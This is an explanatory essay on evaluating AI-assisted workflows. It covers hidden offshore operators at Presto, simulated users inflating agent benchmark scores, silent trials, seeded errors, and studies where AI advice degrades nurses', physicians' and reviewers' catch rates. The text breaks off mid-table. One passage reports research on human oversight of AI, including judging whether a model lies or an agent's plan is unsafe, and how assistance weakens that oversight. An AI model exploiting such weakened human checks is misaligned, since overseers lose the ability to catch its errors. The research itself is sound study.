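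Crash statistics don't show how often a supervised car would crash on its own, because a crash under supervision usually requires both the car and the driver to fail. Suppose a car makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 10,000 miles, and its driver prevents 99 out of 100 of those crashes. The record will show one crash per million miles, when there would have been a hundred without the driver. A driver can also cause a crash that the car would have avoided. Adding disengagements to crashes doesn't give the car's own crash rate either, because many disengagements interrupt something that would have ended harmlessly. To estimate that rate, evaluators have to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

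### Operators whom nobody counts

A company can count interventions accurately and still mislead people about whose interventions it counted. Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In a January 2023 presentation to investors, it claimed that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that this rate covered only intervention by restaurant staff. Presto also employed people off site, mostly in the Philippines and India, who read a transcript of the customer's speech and entered the order.

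These workers entered every order taken with the first version of Presto's own technology, which the company began to deploy in September 2022. They entered about 70% of orders with a more advanced version that it piloted from June 2023. The SEC quotes an executive who objected in January 2023 that the company was not telling investors that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

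The order concerns what Presto told investors, but a restaurant chain evaluating the system could have made the same mistake on its own. Its staff would have truthfully reported that they rarely had to step in, and the food orders would have been mostly right. Nothing at the restaurant would have shown that a person in another country had typed them. An evaluator therefore needs to find out who handles the model's output before it takes effect by asking the vendor as well as the buyer, and needs the vendor's logs to check the answer.

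## Testing the model alone on the same cases

Once an evaluator knows who handles a model's output, the next step is to run the model on the same cases without those people. This is simple for a task such as reading an X-ray, where the evaluator gives the model the same image and scores its answer. But many tasks are conversations, and it is less obvious how to test a model alone on those.

### What "alone" means in an interactive task

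τ-bench tests AI agents in customer service for an airline or a shop, where they can look up and change records and must follow the company's policies. One task is to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent's first message will probably be a question about dates, which gives an evaluator nothing to score. If nobody answers, the agent will fail because it doesn't know the date, and the evaluator will learn little about its skill.

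An evaluator can therefore mean three different things by testing the model alone:

| What the evaluator scores | Question it answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The first draft, saved from the real workflow | How much did people improve on what the model first gave them? | The operator's prompt may have steered the model, and the model had no chance to fix its own mistakes |
| An unaided agent run, from a standard task description until the agent stops | What would happen if the organisation removed the people? | The model may fail only because it lacked a fact that a person would have supplied |
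| A run with scripted user replies | Can the model do the task for a user who supplies facts but corrects nothing? | The replies may give away too much or too little |

The same model can have a different error rate, e, in each kind of run. For example, a coding agent's first draft might fail tests that the agent would have run and passed an hour later. Someone deciding whether to cut review staff needs the error rate from the unaided run, or from the scripted run if customers will still be available to answer questions.

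The "script" is often another language model playing the user, and the choice of that model affects the result. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people, who attempted the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated customers tended to give all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they changed their approach without complaint, where people would object. Overall, the simulated customers made the tasks easier and inflated the agent's success rate.

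When the aim is to test the model alone, a simulated customer who volunteers everything is a problem because that does part of the agent's job. But the evaluator does want a customer who never objects to a mistake, because an objection is a form of correction.

The size of the distortion varies a lot. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared success rates on tasks of similar difficulty. Rates with GPT-4o playing the customer differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, hardly more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. With HumanLike-7B, a small model trained for human-like behaviour, the gap was 22 points. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports better results for specially trained simulators. With an agent built on GPT-5.5, every off-the-shelf simulator was off by at least 14.9 points and every trained one by at most 10.3. If a model's true error rate were 20%, a simulator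 that was off by 15 points could make it look like 5% or 35%.

Checking the simulator helps, but current checks miss some problems. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user had broken its own instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs, so the agent may not deserve all the credit for them. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), altering a simulator to give one agent more favourable feedback changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of three sets of quality checks detected the alteration. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulators are miscalibrated across difficulty levels, so subtracting a fixed number of points won't correct the scores.

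An organisation with good logs can write a more realistic script from what its operators told the model, keeping the facts and removing the corrections. It can then have people play the user on a small sample of tasks to see whether the success rate changes.

### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, the model runs on live cases as they arrive, but nobody who handles those cases sees its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The researchers measured its accuracy by AUC, where 1 means the model always ranks an affected infant above an unaffected one and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUC was 0.90 before the trial and 0.50 during it. The patients' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the format of the images had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the model scored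 between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

Had clinicians seen the original predictions, their corrections might have hidden this failure.

Hiding a model's predictions from clinicians during a test also keeps the predictions from influencing the outcomes they are checked against. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and compared them with the actual stays. If staff had seen a prediction of five days, they might have planned the discharge for day five.

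A silent trial measures e but not the catch rate, c, or the introduced error rate, h, because operators see no output that they could correct or make worse. For similar reasons, *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that silent deployment cannot directly establish whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload. A silent trial can also show how people perform on the same cases without the model, which makes it most valuable before launch, since few people may still be working unaided afterwards. It suits predictions and drafts better than agents, because an agent running silently cannot ask a customer for missing details, such as a date.

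Many published silent trials are weaker evidence than they could be. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 from 2015 to 2025. Most reported AUC or similar statistics, but far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against a clinical answer established on site. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials, though the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes a project, CANAIRI, that is developing some.

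### Replaying past tasks

If the workflow is already live, the evaluator can *replay* past tasks, running them again with the model alone or the human alone. Replaying the model is usually easier. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that an evaluator can run a model on an old loan application to see what it would have recommended, but cannot learn how an officer who had AI help would have decided without it. A human-only replay therefore needs a different person, or the same person after enough time to forget the case.

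A fair replay requires the inputs as they stood when the task began. By the time of the replay, a code repository may contain the engineer's fix, and a patient's chart may contain the diagnosis. The evaluator also has to use the same version of the model, and to disconnect its tools from live systems so that a replayed agent can't send a customer a second refund.

Models often give different answers to the same input, so a replay may not reproduce the output the operator saw. The original outputs, if the organisation kept them, are therefore better for measuring how many errors the operators caught. Replaying each task several times gives a better estimate of how the model would perform without operators in future than replaying it once.

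### When the reference answer came from the model

Scoring the model alone requires a correct answer for each case, and the finished work is the most convenient source. But if operators produced that work by editing the model's draft, it will contain the errors they missed. The model then gets credit for repeating those errors, and a better model loses marks for avoiding them.

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 drafts, operators corrected 50 of the model's 80 errors, missed 30 and spoiled 5 correct drafts. An evaluator who scores those drafts against the signed notes will count 55 errors, because the signed notes differ from the drafts only where operators corrected an error or spoiled a correct draft. The 30 missed errors and 5 spoiled drafts leave 35 signed notes wrong. If a new model makes only 40 errors, all in cases where the signed note is right, its drafts for those 35 cases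 are correct. The evaluator still marks them wrong because they differ from the signed notes, and counts 75 errors in total. The new model therefore appears to make about a third more errors than the old one, although it makes half as many.

The remedy is to have people who have not seen any model's draft write the reference from the original evidence, such as the recording. Where experts disagree about the evidence itself, as pathologists often do, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several experts, additional laboratory tests or the patient's later outcome. If that is too expensive for every case, the evaluator can re-examine the cases where the model and the finished work disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree. The sample is needed to find errors that appear in both.

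### When the outcome depends on the operator

In some workflows, the operator's decision determines whether anyone can find out the right answer, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*. D'Amour encountered it while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have refused, the repayment data showed whether the officer or the model was right. But there was no repayment data for applications that the officer had refused and the model would have approved.

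*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an evaluator can learn despite the missing outcomes. It uses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk from their age and criminal history, and recommends one of the two options. The trial covered 1,891 cases and randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

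The judge can mistakenly release someone on a signature who is then arrested again, which court records show. The judge can also mistakenly require bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature, but no record can show that mistake.

Randomisation makes it possible to compare the judge's performance with and without the PSA, because about the same share of each group would have avoided another arrest if released on a signature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the group without the PSA are released on a signature and not arrested again, compared with 57% of the group with it. The other 3% must have had to post bail, so the PSA raised the rate of needless bail by 3 points, even though nobody knows the rate itself in either group. If releases followed by an arrest also fell from 16% to 14%, the PSA caused a net increase in mistakes of 1 point.

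The PSA never decided a case alone, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case. When the PSA recommended bail and the judge released the person, the records show whether release was the right decision. The uncertainty comes from cases in which the PSA recommended release but the judge did not release the person. The 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports 89 such cases (9.4%) among the 943 in which the judge did not see the recommendation.

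The judge was right every time if all 89 would have been arrested again, and the PSA was right every time if none would have been, so the difference between the two error rates could lie anywhere in a range almost 19 points wide. The researchers narrow the range by also using the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, because the judge and the PSA agreed on release more often in those cases (57.3% of cases against 54.1%).

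Showing the judge the recommendation made no significant difference to the error rate. The PSA alone would have required needless bail more often than the judge did. The judge did better overall if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show which did better. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

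An evaluator can use the same method for a model that was not in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues did so with Llama 3, an older language model, and found that it, too, would have required needless bail more often than the judge. Llama 3 had only 12 facts about each person, whereas a judge may notice things at a hearing that nobody writes down.

The method assumes that seeing the recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. This may not hold when the same judge works both with and without AI. A judge who has seen hundreds of recommendations may learn to predict them. Decisions made with and without the tool would then look more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's effect.

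### Replaying only some of the tasks

For other tasks, such as code that either passes its tests or doesn't, the evaluator can score any replay directly. The obstacle is then cost, because running an agent takes computing time and checking its work may take an expert's time. An evaluator can save money by replaying a random sample of cases, and can sample some kinds of task more often than others as long as the probability of selecting each case is known.

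Suppose a workflow has handled 1,000 tasks, of which 100 look high-risk. The evaluator replays all 100 with the model alone, along with 180 of the 900 low-risk tasks, chosen at random. The model fails 20 of the high-risk tasks and 9 of the low-risk ones. Because the evaluator replayed one in five low-risk tasks, each failure there counts as five. The estimate is 20 + 9 × 5 = 65 failures in 1,000 tasks, so e is 6.5%.

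This method is called *inverse-probability weighting* because it weights each result by one divided by its probability of selection. Without it, the evaluator would divide 29 failures by 280 replays and get 10.4%, which is too high because high-risk tasks make up more than a third of the replays but only a tenth of the work.

Suppose a full check of the workflow's results finds 5 errors. If operators introduced none of them (h = 0), they must have caught 60 of the 65 failures, a catch rate of about 92%. If they introduced 3 of the 5, they must have caught 63, or about 97%.

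These figures are less precise than they look. With only 9 low-risk failures, a 95% confidence interval for e runs from roughly 4% to 9%, which puts the catch rate between about 88% and 94% even if h is zero. In an interactive task, the calculation also counts failures that operators prevented as catches, even when they steered the model before it produced any wrong output. The result then measures everything people contributed, so an evaluator shouldn't present it as the catch rate of reviewers alone.

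Weighting can correct a sample only if the evaluator knows how likely each task was to be selected. If the evaluator replays only the tasks that operators complained about, those probabilities are unknown, so the evaluator cannot tell how many failures each task represents.

### Does the workflow beat both alternatives?

Khosravi and Huo use the same weighting to decide whether a workflow is worth keeping. They argue that a workflow should beat both the human alone and the model alone, because the organisation could switch to either. The model alone did better than the workflow in their six clinical settings, but the workflow in a coding benchmark they cite beat both.

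Their method begins with a *pilot*, a small set of tasks on which the evaluator runs the workflow, the human alone and the model alone. The pilot gives a rough estimate of how much better the workflow performs than either alone. It also shows which results are hard to predict from information already recorded, such as the number of test failures or the running time.

Each remaining task then gets two replay probabilities, one for the human alone and one for the model alone. The probability rises with the square root of how unpredictable the result is and falls with the square root of the replay's cost, so a replay that costs four times as much is half as likely, other things being equal. More of the budget also goes to whichever comparison is harder to settle, usually because the workflow's lead is small or the results are noisy. Every task keeps at least a small chance of each replay.

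To estimate the workflow's lead over the model alone, the evaluator predicts the lead on each task and corrects the prediction if there is a replay. Suppose the workflow succeeds at a task, which counts as 1. The pilot suggests that the model alone succeeds at 90% of such tasks, and the replay probability is 0.2. Without a replay, the estimated lead is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With a replay, the evaluator adjusts this estimate by the prediction's error times 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate becomes 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 4.6 if the model fails the replay and 0.1 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.4 if it succeeds.

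These numbers are meaningless for a single task, but their average is right even when the prediction is wrong. A bad prediction only makes the estimate noisier. If the workflow always succeeds at such tasks and the model alone actually succeeds at 95% of them, the average is 0.05, which is the workflow's true lead over the model alone.

Finally, the evaluator calculates a lower 95% confidence bound for each lead and concludes that the workflow beats both alternatives only if both bounds are above zero. An organisation that wants a minimum improvement can set a threshold above zero. Testing two leads does not require a stricter standard for each, because if the workflow is really no better than one of the alternatives, the bound for that lead will be above zero only about 5% of the time, whatever the other lead is.

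Khosravi and Huo compared their rule against giving all tasks equal probabilities and against *Neyman allocation*, a standard method based on uncertainty and cost but not on how close each comparison is. For each situation below, they simulated 20,000 evaluations, each with a pilot of 500 tasks, 3,000 further tasks and a budget of about 1,200 replays. The figures are the share of evaluations whose result was that the workflow beats both alternatives.

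| Workflow's true lead | Khosravi and Huo's rule | Neyman allocation | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points over the human, 16 over the model | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| 4 points over each | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| None over the human | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

The conclusion is correct in the first two rows and false in the last. The rule does best when one comparison is clearly harder, because it can move replays to that comparison. When the two are equally hard, moving replays gains nothing, and a noisy pilot may make one look harder by chance. The rule's advantage was also smaller when human replays cost more. It led Neyman allocation by 84.0% to 76.9% when human replays cost twice as much as model replays, but the two were almost level at ten times the cost (37.6% against 37.0%). This matters because an hour of a senior engineer's time can easily cost more than ten times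 as much as an agent's run.

The number of tasks mattered much more than the choice of rule. When the combined workflow led the human alone by 4 points and the model alone by 16, both rules gave the right conclusion about 30% of the time with 1,000 tasks and at least 97% of the time with 10,000. An evaluation may therefore fail to show an advantage because it has too few tasks.

The pilot also adds 1,000 replays, because it runs 500 tasks both ways. That is nearly as many as the main budget, and the comparison above does not count them against the rule. In a more abstract simulation that did count the pilot, the rule still beat an even split by 76.3% to 60.1%, but the pilot took only a tenth of the budget and one comparison was much harder than the other. An evaluator with no reason to expect such an imbalance can reasonably give every task the same probability. In the first two situations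 in the table, equal probabilities came within a point of Neyman allocation, and they do not need a pilot to set them.

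## Measuring how many errors operators catch

Replaying tasks estimates the catch rate only indirectly. A more direct method is to plant known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among the real cases and count how many the operators correct. The evaluator knows where each one is, so missed errors are as easy to count as caught ones.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many airports already measure how often screeners catch bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of passengers' bags. Real weapons are too rare to judge a screener by, so these airports use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. The system records whether the screener flags it and gives the screener feedback. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

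In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected weapons on average. They had 51 screeners rate how realistic 600 of the images looked. By these ratings, 34% of projected images were unrealistic. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay in an implausible place, such as on top of a small purse. About 65% of images of loose items in a tray were unrealistic, compared with only 8% of images of bags.

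An unrealistic weapon should be easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how often screeners would find a real weapon. They still consider the rate useful for comparing screeners, because those with higher hit rates also do better in a separate certification test.

Airports also use the system to improve detection, because people miss more weapons when weapons are rare, and the projected images make them appear more often. Planting errors in an AI workflow for a month may likewise raise the rate at which operators catch errors. If the planting then stops, the measured rate may be too high for the months that follow.

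### What 60 seeded errors can show

Suppose an evaluator plants 60 errors in AI-drafted letters and the operators correct 45 of them. The estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions).

That range is wide in practice. If the operators also corrected 90 of the model's own errors during the test, a catch rate of 75% implies that the model made 120 errors and the operators missed 30. At 84% they would have missed about 17, and at 63% about 53. Planting 240 errors instead of 60 would roughly halve the width of the interval, to between 69% and 80%.

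The mix of errors also matters because, as with the clinic letters earlier, an average can hide a low catch rate for plausible errors. If operators caught all 30 garbled sentences but only 15 of 30 believable wrong doses, their overall catch rate would be 75%, but their rate for wrong doses would be 50%. With only 30 wrong doses, the interval for that second estimate would run from 33% to 67%.

The evaluator also has to prevent seeded errors from doing harm. A screener who misses a projected gun lets through a harmless bag, but a wrong dose in a letter will reach the patient unless the software restores the original text after the operator signs. Seeded errors don't measure the introduced error rate, h, so the evaluator also needs to include outputs known to be correct and count how many the operators make incorrect.

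### Making planted errors resemble natural ones

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to plant errors for people who check AI-labelled data. The evaluator can alter the model's output, which is easy to do on a large scale but may produce mistakes that the model would never make. The evaluator can also reuse past model mistakes that people corrected. These are natural, but the set leaves out the errors that everyone misses. Adding errors that only a later audit found would make it more representative.

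Errors that an evaluator inserts into outputs can be easier to catch than the model's own errors. If an evaluator changes a dose in a letter's medication list but leaves the right dose in the summary, the letter contradicts itself. A model that had transcribed the dose incorrectly might have written the same wrong dose in both places.

Planted errors can also be too hard to catch. A model that mistranscribes a noisy stretch of conversation may make several mistakes in one paragraph, and the most obvious one alerts the reader to the rest. A single error planted in a clean draft has no other mistakes near it to prompt a closer look. Operators also learn where a model tends to go wrong, and a planted error may be somewhere they have learned not to look. An evaluator who wants a demanding test may also choose unusually subtle errors, like the silent defects that programmers often miss in generated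 code.

One check is to show operators a mixture of planted and natural errors and ask which are which. If they can't tell, that is reassuring, but it doesn't prove the two kinds are equally hard to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that screeners could report only the flaws they consciously noticed, and that screeners rarely see real weapons for comparison. A better check is to audit a sample of finished work, calculate the operators' catch rate for the model's own errors, and see whether it matches their rate for planted ones.

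### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

If planting errors is too risky, the evaluator can have two people review the same outputs separately. Suppose the first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 24 found by both. The first reviewer caught 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If that reviewer caught 80% of all errors, there were about 50 in total (40 ÷ 0.8). Together, the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so about 4 were missed by both.

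Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching and marking some animals and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more or less likely to be found by the other. That is often false, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose the outputs also contain 10 omissions that neither reviewer could notice without the original recording. The counts of 40, 30 and 24 stay the same, and so does the estimate of 4 missed errors, but the true number is 14. The first reviewer's catch rate is then 40 out of 60, or 67%, instead of the estimated 80%.

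If two reviewers divide the work, with one concentrating on doses and the other on dates, their lists of errors will overlap very little and the estimate of the total number of errors will be too high.

Using an AI as the second reviewer may help, though it also tends to miss some of the same errors as people. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors coincide, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that both parties always fail on the same questions. They found 0.41 for a person paired with a model and 0.60 for two models from different companies. A person and a model are therefore a better pair for this purpose than two models, but their shared errors would still make the estimate of missed errors too low.

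### How assistance changes which errors people correct

Shi and colleagues also show why an evaluator should not infer the catch rate from overall accuracy. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. Some committees of three worked without help, and others had one of the two kinds of assistance described earlier. In the first kind, Sonnet supplied the three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The most common answer counted as the committee's.

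Committees without help were right on 62.5% of questions, and those with candidate answers on 61.7%, which looks like almost no change. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On those it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. For every 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

| | Committee right without help | Committee right with candidate answers |
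|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| All 1,000 questions | 625 | 617 |

The committees with candidate answers avoided 48 mistakes but also lost 56 answers that could have corrected Sonnet's. This loss is serious if human review is meant to catch the model's errors, and the overall accuracy does not show it.

The second method, in which Google's Gemini split each question into parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong. Both methods also made committees worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans. Committees without help identified 89.7% of these plans, while those given candidate answers identified 81.2% and those given the split questions identified 84.9%.

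When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list of candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time in a test of lie detection and 16% in one about emotional conversations. They can't simply have been deferring to the model's ranking, because they saw the candidates in random order and didn't know which one the model had ranked first. Perhaps the wrong answers that a model ranks highly also appeal to people.

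These comparisons between conditions do not prove causal effects. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. Different kinds of people may have signed up for each condition.

They also found a problem in their own data that other evaluators could easily run into. On one dataset, including older responses meant that about seven people had answered each question without help, compared with three with help. A vote among seven people is usually more accurate than a vote among three, so the unassisted condition looked better than it was. They removed the older responses before calculating the results above.

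### Nurses with misleading predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods describe an experiment on what happens when the quality of the AI's advice varies in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten past cases from intensive care. Participants rated their concern about each patient, and did well if they gave higher ratings to the patients who went on to have emergencies. They worked under four conditions: with no AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

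Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The scale measures how well people separated emergencies from other cases, so a loss of 100% would mean that they no longer distinguished the two, and a loss of 120% would mean that they were more worried about the wrong patients. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction "swept everything else away". Adding notes to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the notes didn't support it.

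The nurses followed the algorithm's misleading predictions on some cases that they found easy without it. Someone who had tested the nurses and the algorithm separately would have expected the nurses to catch those errors. This is strong evidence that an evaluator has to measure the catch rate while operators can see the model's output.

The study is less informative about how often such failures happen, because most participants were undergraduates, there were only ten cases, and the researchers deliberately included good, mediocre and poor predictions. Including all three was sensible, since a random sample from an accurate model would contain few badly misleading outputs. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) lists testing across this range as one of the team's two minimum requirements for evaluations, along with testing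 people and AI together.

### Physicians with a failing AI

A model can also get worse while people are using it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had set its advice by hand to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

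Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The AI alone scored 90% in the first block, so participants must have introduced errors. The AI was right about nine of the block's ten recordings, and participants gave a wrong answer on between 10% and 21% of those nine, depending on how often they caught the one mistake. In the last block every AI suggestion was wrong, so participants' 58.3% accuracy is also the share of errors they caught. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have caught 50%.

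In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system was broken. The poor result may partly reflect that mismatch, and may not represent subtler failures. Even with this extra sign, only 6 of the 48 people mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed. An organisation should therefore not rely on its operators to report that a model has deteriorated. It can instead compare samples of the model's output with independently established answers.

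### Asking people to judge first

The heart-sound study found no overall benefit from a popular remedy, which is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Half of the participants did this and could then revise their answer. In the last block, they ended up with 52.1% correct, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, that gap is only weak evidence that answering first does harm.

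In the last three blocks, participants' first answers were better than their final ones. The accuracy of the first answers stayed about the same throughout, while participants' confidence in them fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people began to doubt their own judgement rather than the AI's. If that is right, the problem was letting people change good answers, and an organisation could avoid it by keeping the first answer as a separate vote.

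A *hybrid confirmation tree* does this. A person and the model judge each case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model is right 90% of the time, each person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the tree works as follows:

1. The model is wrong in 100 cases. The first person agrees with it in 20 of these and disagrees in 80. The second person sides with the first in 64 of the 80, so 36 errors remain.
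2. The model is right in 900 cases. The first person disagrees in 180, and the second person sides with the first in 36 of those, which introduces 36 errors.

The tree makes 72 errors in total, compared with 100 for the model alone, 200 for one person alone, and 104 for a majority vote of three people. The vote would also need three judgements per case, while the tree needs an average of 1.26. In the earlier formula, the tree's catch rate is 64% and its introduced error rate is 4%. A single person who always had the final say would catch more of the model's errors (80%), but would also spoil 20% of the correct outputs.

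The advantage depends on people and the model making different mistakes. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time on the cases the model gets wrong. Both people are then right in only about 16 of those 100 cases, which leaves 84 errors. They also introduce about 22 errors in cases the model got right, so the total is 106, slightly more than the 100 the model makes alone. Keeping judgements separate prevents the AI's advice from creating shared errors, but it doesn't remove errors that people and the model would share anyway.

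Shi and colleagues tested other ways of combining separate human and model answers, using rules that chose between them according to confidence. They tested 260 combinations of datasets and methods. Even the best-performing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the human or the model alone, whichever was better.

Another approach is to show people the evidence but withhold the model's conclusion. According to Shi and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found that raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without a verdict. Unlike the tree, this approach needs only one person per case, but it works only if the tool can present evidence without revealing the answer. That is easier for a factual question than for a finished letter or program.

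Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Moehring's suggestion to automate decisions where the AI is highly confident and give people the harder cases. That would save effort, but nobody would check the answers where the model is confident but wrong. An organisation that does this should still have people review a random sample of the confident answers.

### Why catch rates fall

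A catch rate measured at launch may fall later, because operators tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer or queues are longer. An evaluator can test both effects by seeding errors in both quiet and busy periods and comparing the catch rates.

Reviewers also have less incentive to look for errors when errors are rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's theory that better AI makes careful human review more expensive to sustain. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer effort worth $1 and catches 80% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, checking makes a correct result 8 percentage points more likely, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile. The minimum bonus rises to $125 at an error rate of 1% and to $1,250 at 0.1%.

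Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows without limit under any scheme that depends only on the accuracy of the results, including random spot checks and bonuses for a high overall score. The pay may grow more slowly than in the example. The proof assumes that employers cannot impose fines and that reviewers care only about pay and effort, though clinicians, for example, usually have other reasons to be careful.

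One solution is to pay reviewers a bonus for correcting errors planted in the model's outputs. Suppose 5% of outputs contain a planted error, a reviewer who checks catches 80% of them, and each correction earns $25. Checking then earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × $25 = $1 per output, which the employer pays. That covers the effort of checking even if the model itself is rarely wrong. Reviewers must not be able to tell which errors are planted, or they will check only the outputs that look suspicious.

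The mathematical model also assumes that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. On a task with only two possible answers, a reviewer could reverse every answer without reading it, collect the bonus for every planted error, and earn $1.25 per output. To prevent this, the employer would also need to include outputs known to be correct and deduct from the bonus when a reviewer changes one.

Better incentives would not necessarily have helped the nurses. Participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were right or wrong, and Morey, Rayo and Woods do not think lack of effort explains the results. A bonus can make reviewers more attentive, but they also need the skill to recognise errors.

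An experiment with radiologists suggests how much that skill matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the right rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced readers 45.5%. When it was correct, the two groups were almost equally accurate (79.7% and 82.3%), so an organisation that looked only at those cases would hardly notice the difference in skill. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so these percentages are not estimates for a real product.

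If relying on AI erodes such skills, the catch rate could fall even though the model and the amount of review stay the same. Schlicker and colleagues cite Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 observational study of endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies as evidence that this may happen. A fall in unaided performance after AI arrives could come from lost skill, but also from different patients, heavier workloads or less effort when the AI is switched off. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need a comparison group that had not used the AI, and ideally random assignment.

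Wharton's article on adding a human also reports Tambe's suggestion to take AI away periodically so that people keep their skills. Evaluators could use those sessions to measure how well people perform alone, provided the cases are equally difficult each time. The sessions should be used alongside tests with seeded errors, because the nurses' results show that people who perform well without AI may still follow it when it is wrong.

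## Clinical diagnosis and patient messages

Clinicians assisted by a model did worse than the model alone in the six settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, and other studies of diagnosis have found the same. But when a model drafts replies to patients, clinicians rewrite or discard most of the drafts, and the replies they send are probably better than the model's.

Clinicians also tend to make different mistakes in the two tasks. They usually have an opinion about a diagnosis already and may reject correct advice, whereas they only have to press "send" on a drafted message and may let a mistake through.

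### Diagnosis with AI, without it, and by AI alone

Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 reads, each one clinician's judgement of one case, from a study of chest X-rays and a study of melanoma, a skin cancer. Clinicians estimated the probability that the patient had the condition, with and without AI support, and the data also include the model's own estimate. An estimate p scores 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. An estimate of 80% therefore scores 0.96 if the patient has the condition and 0.36 if not. The table shows average differences in score, multiplied by 100, with standard errors in brackets.

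| Setting | Reads | Assisted minus unaided clinician | Assisted clinician minus model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
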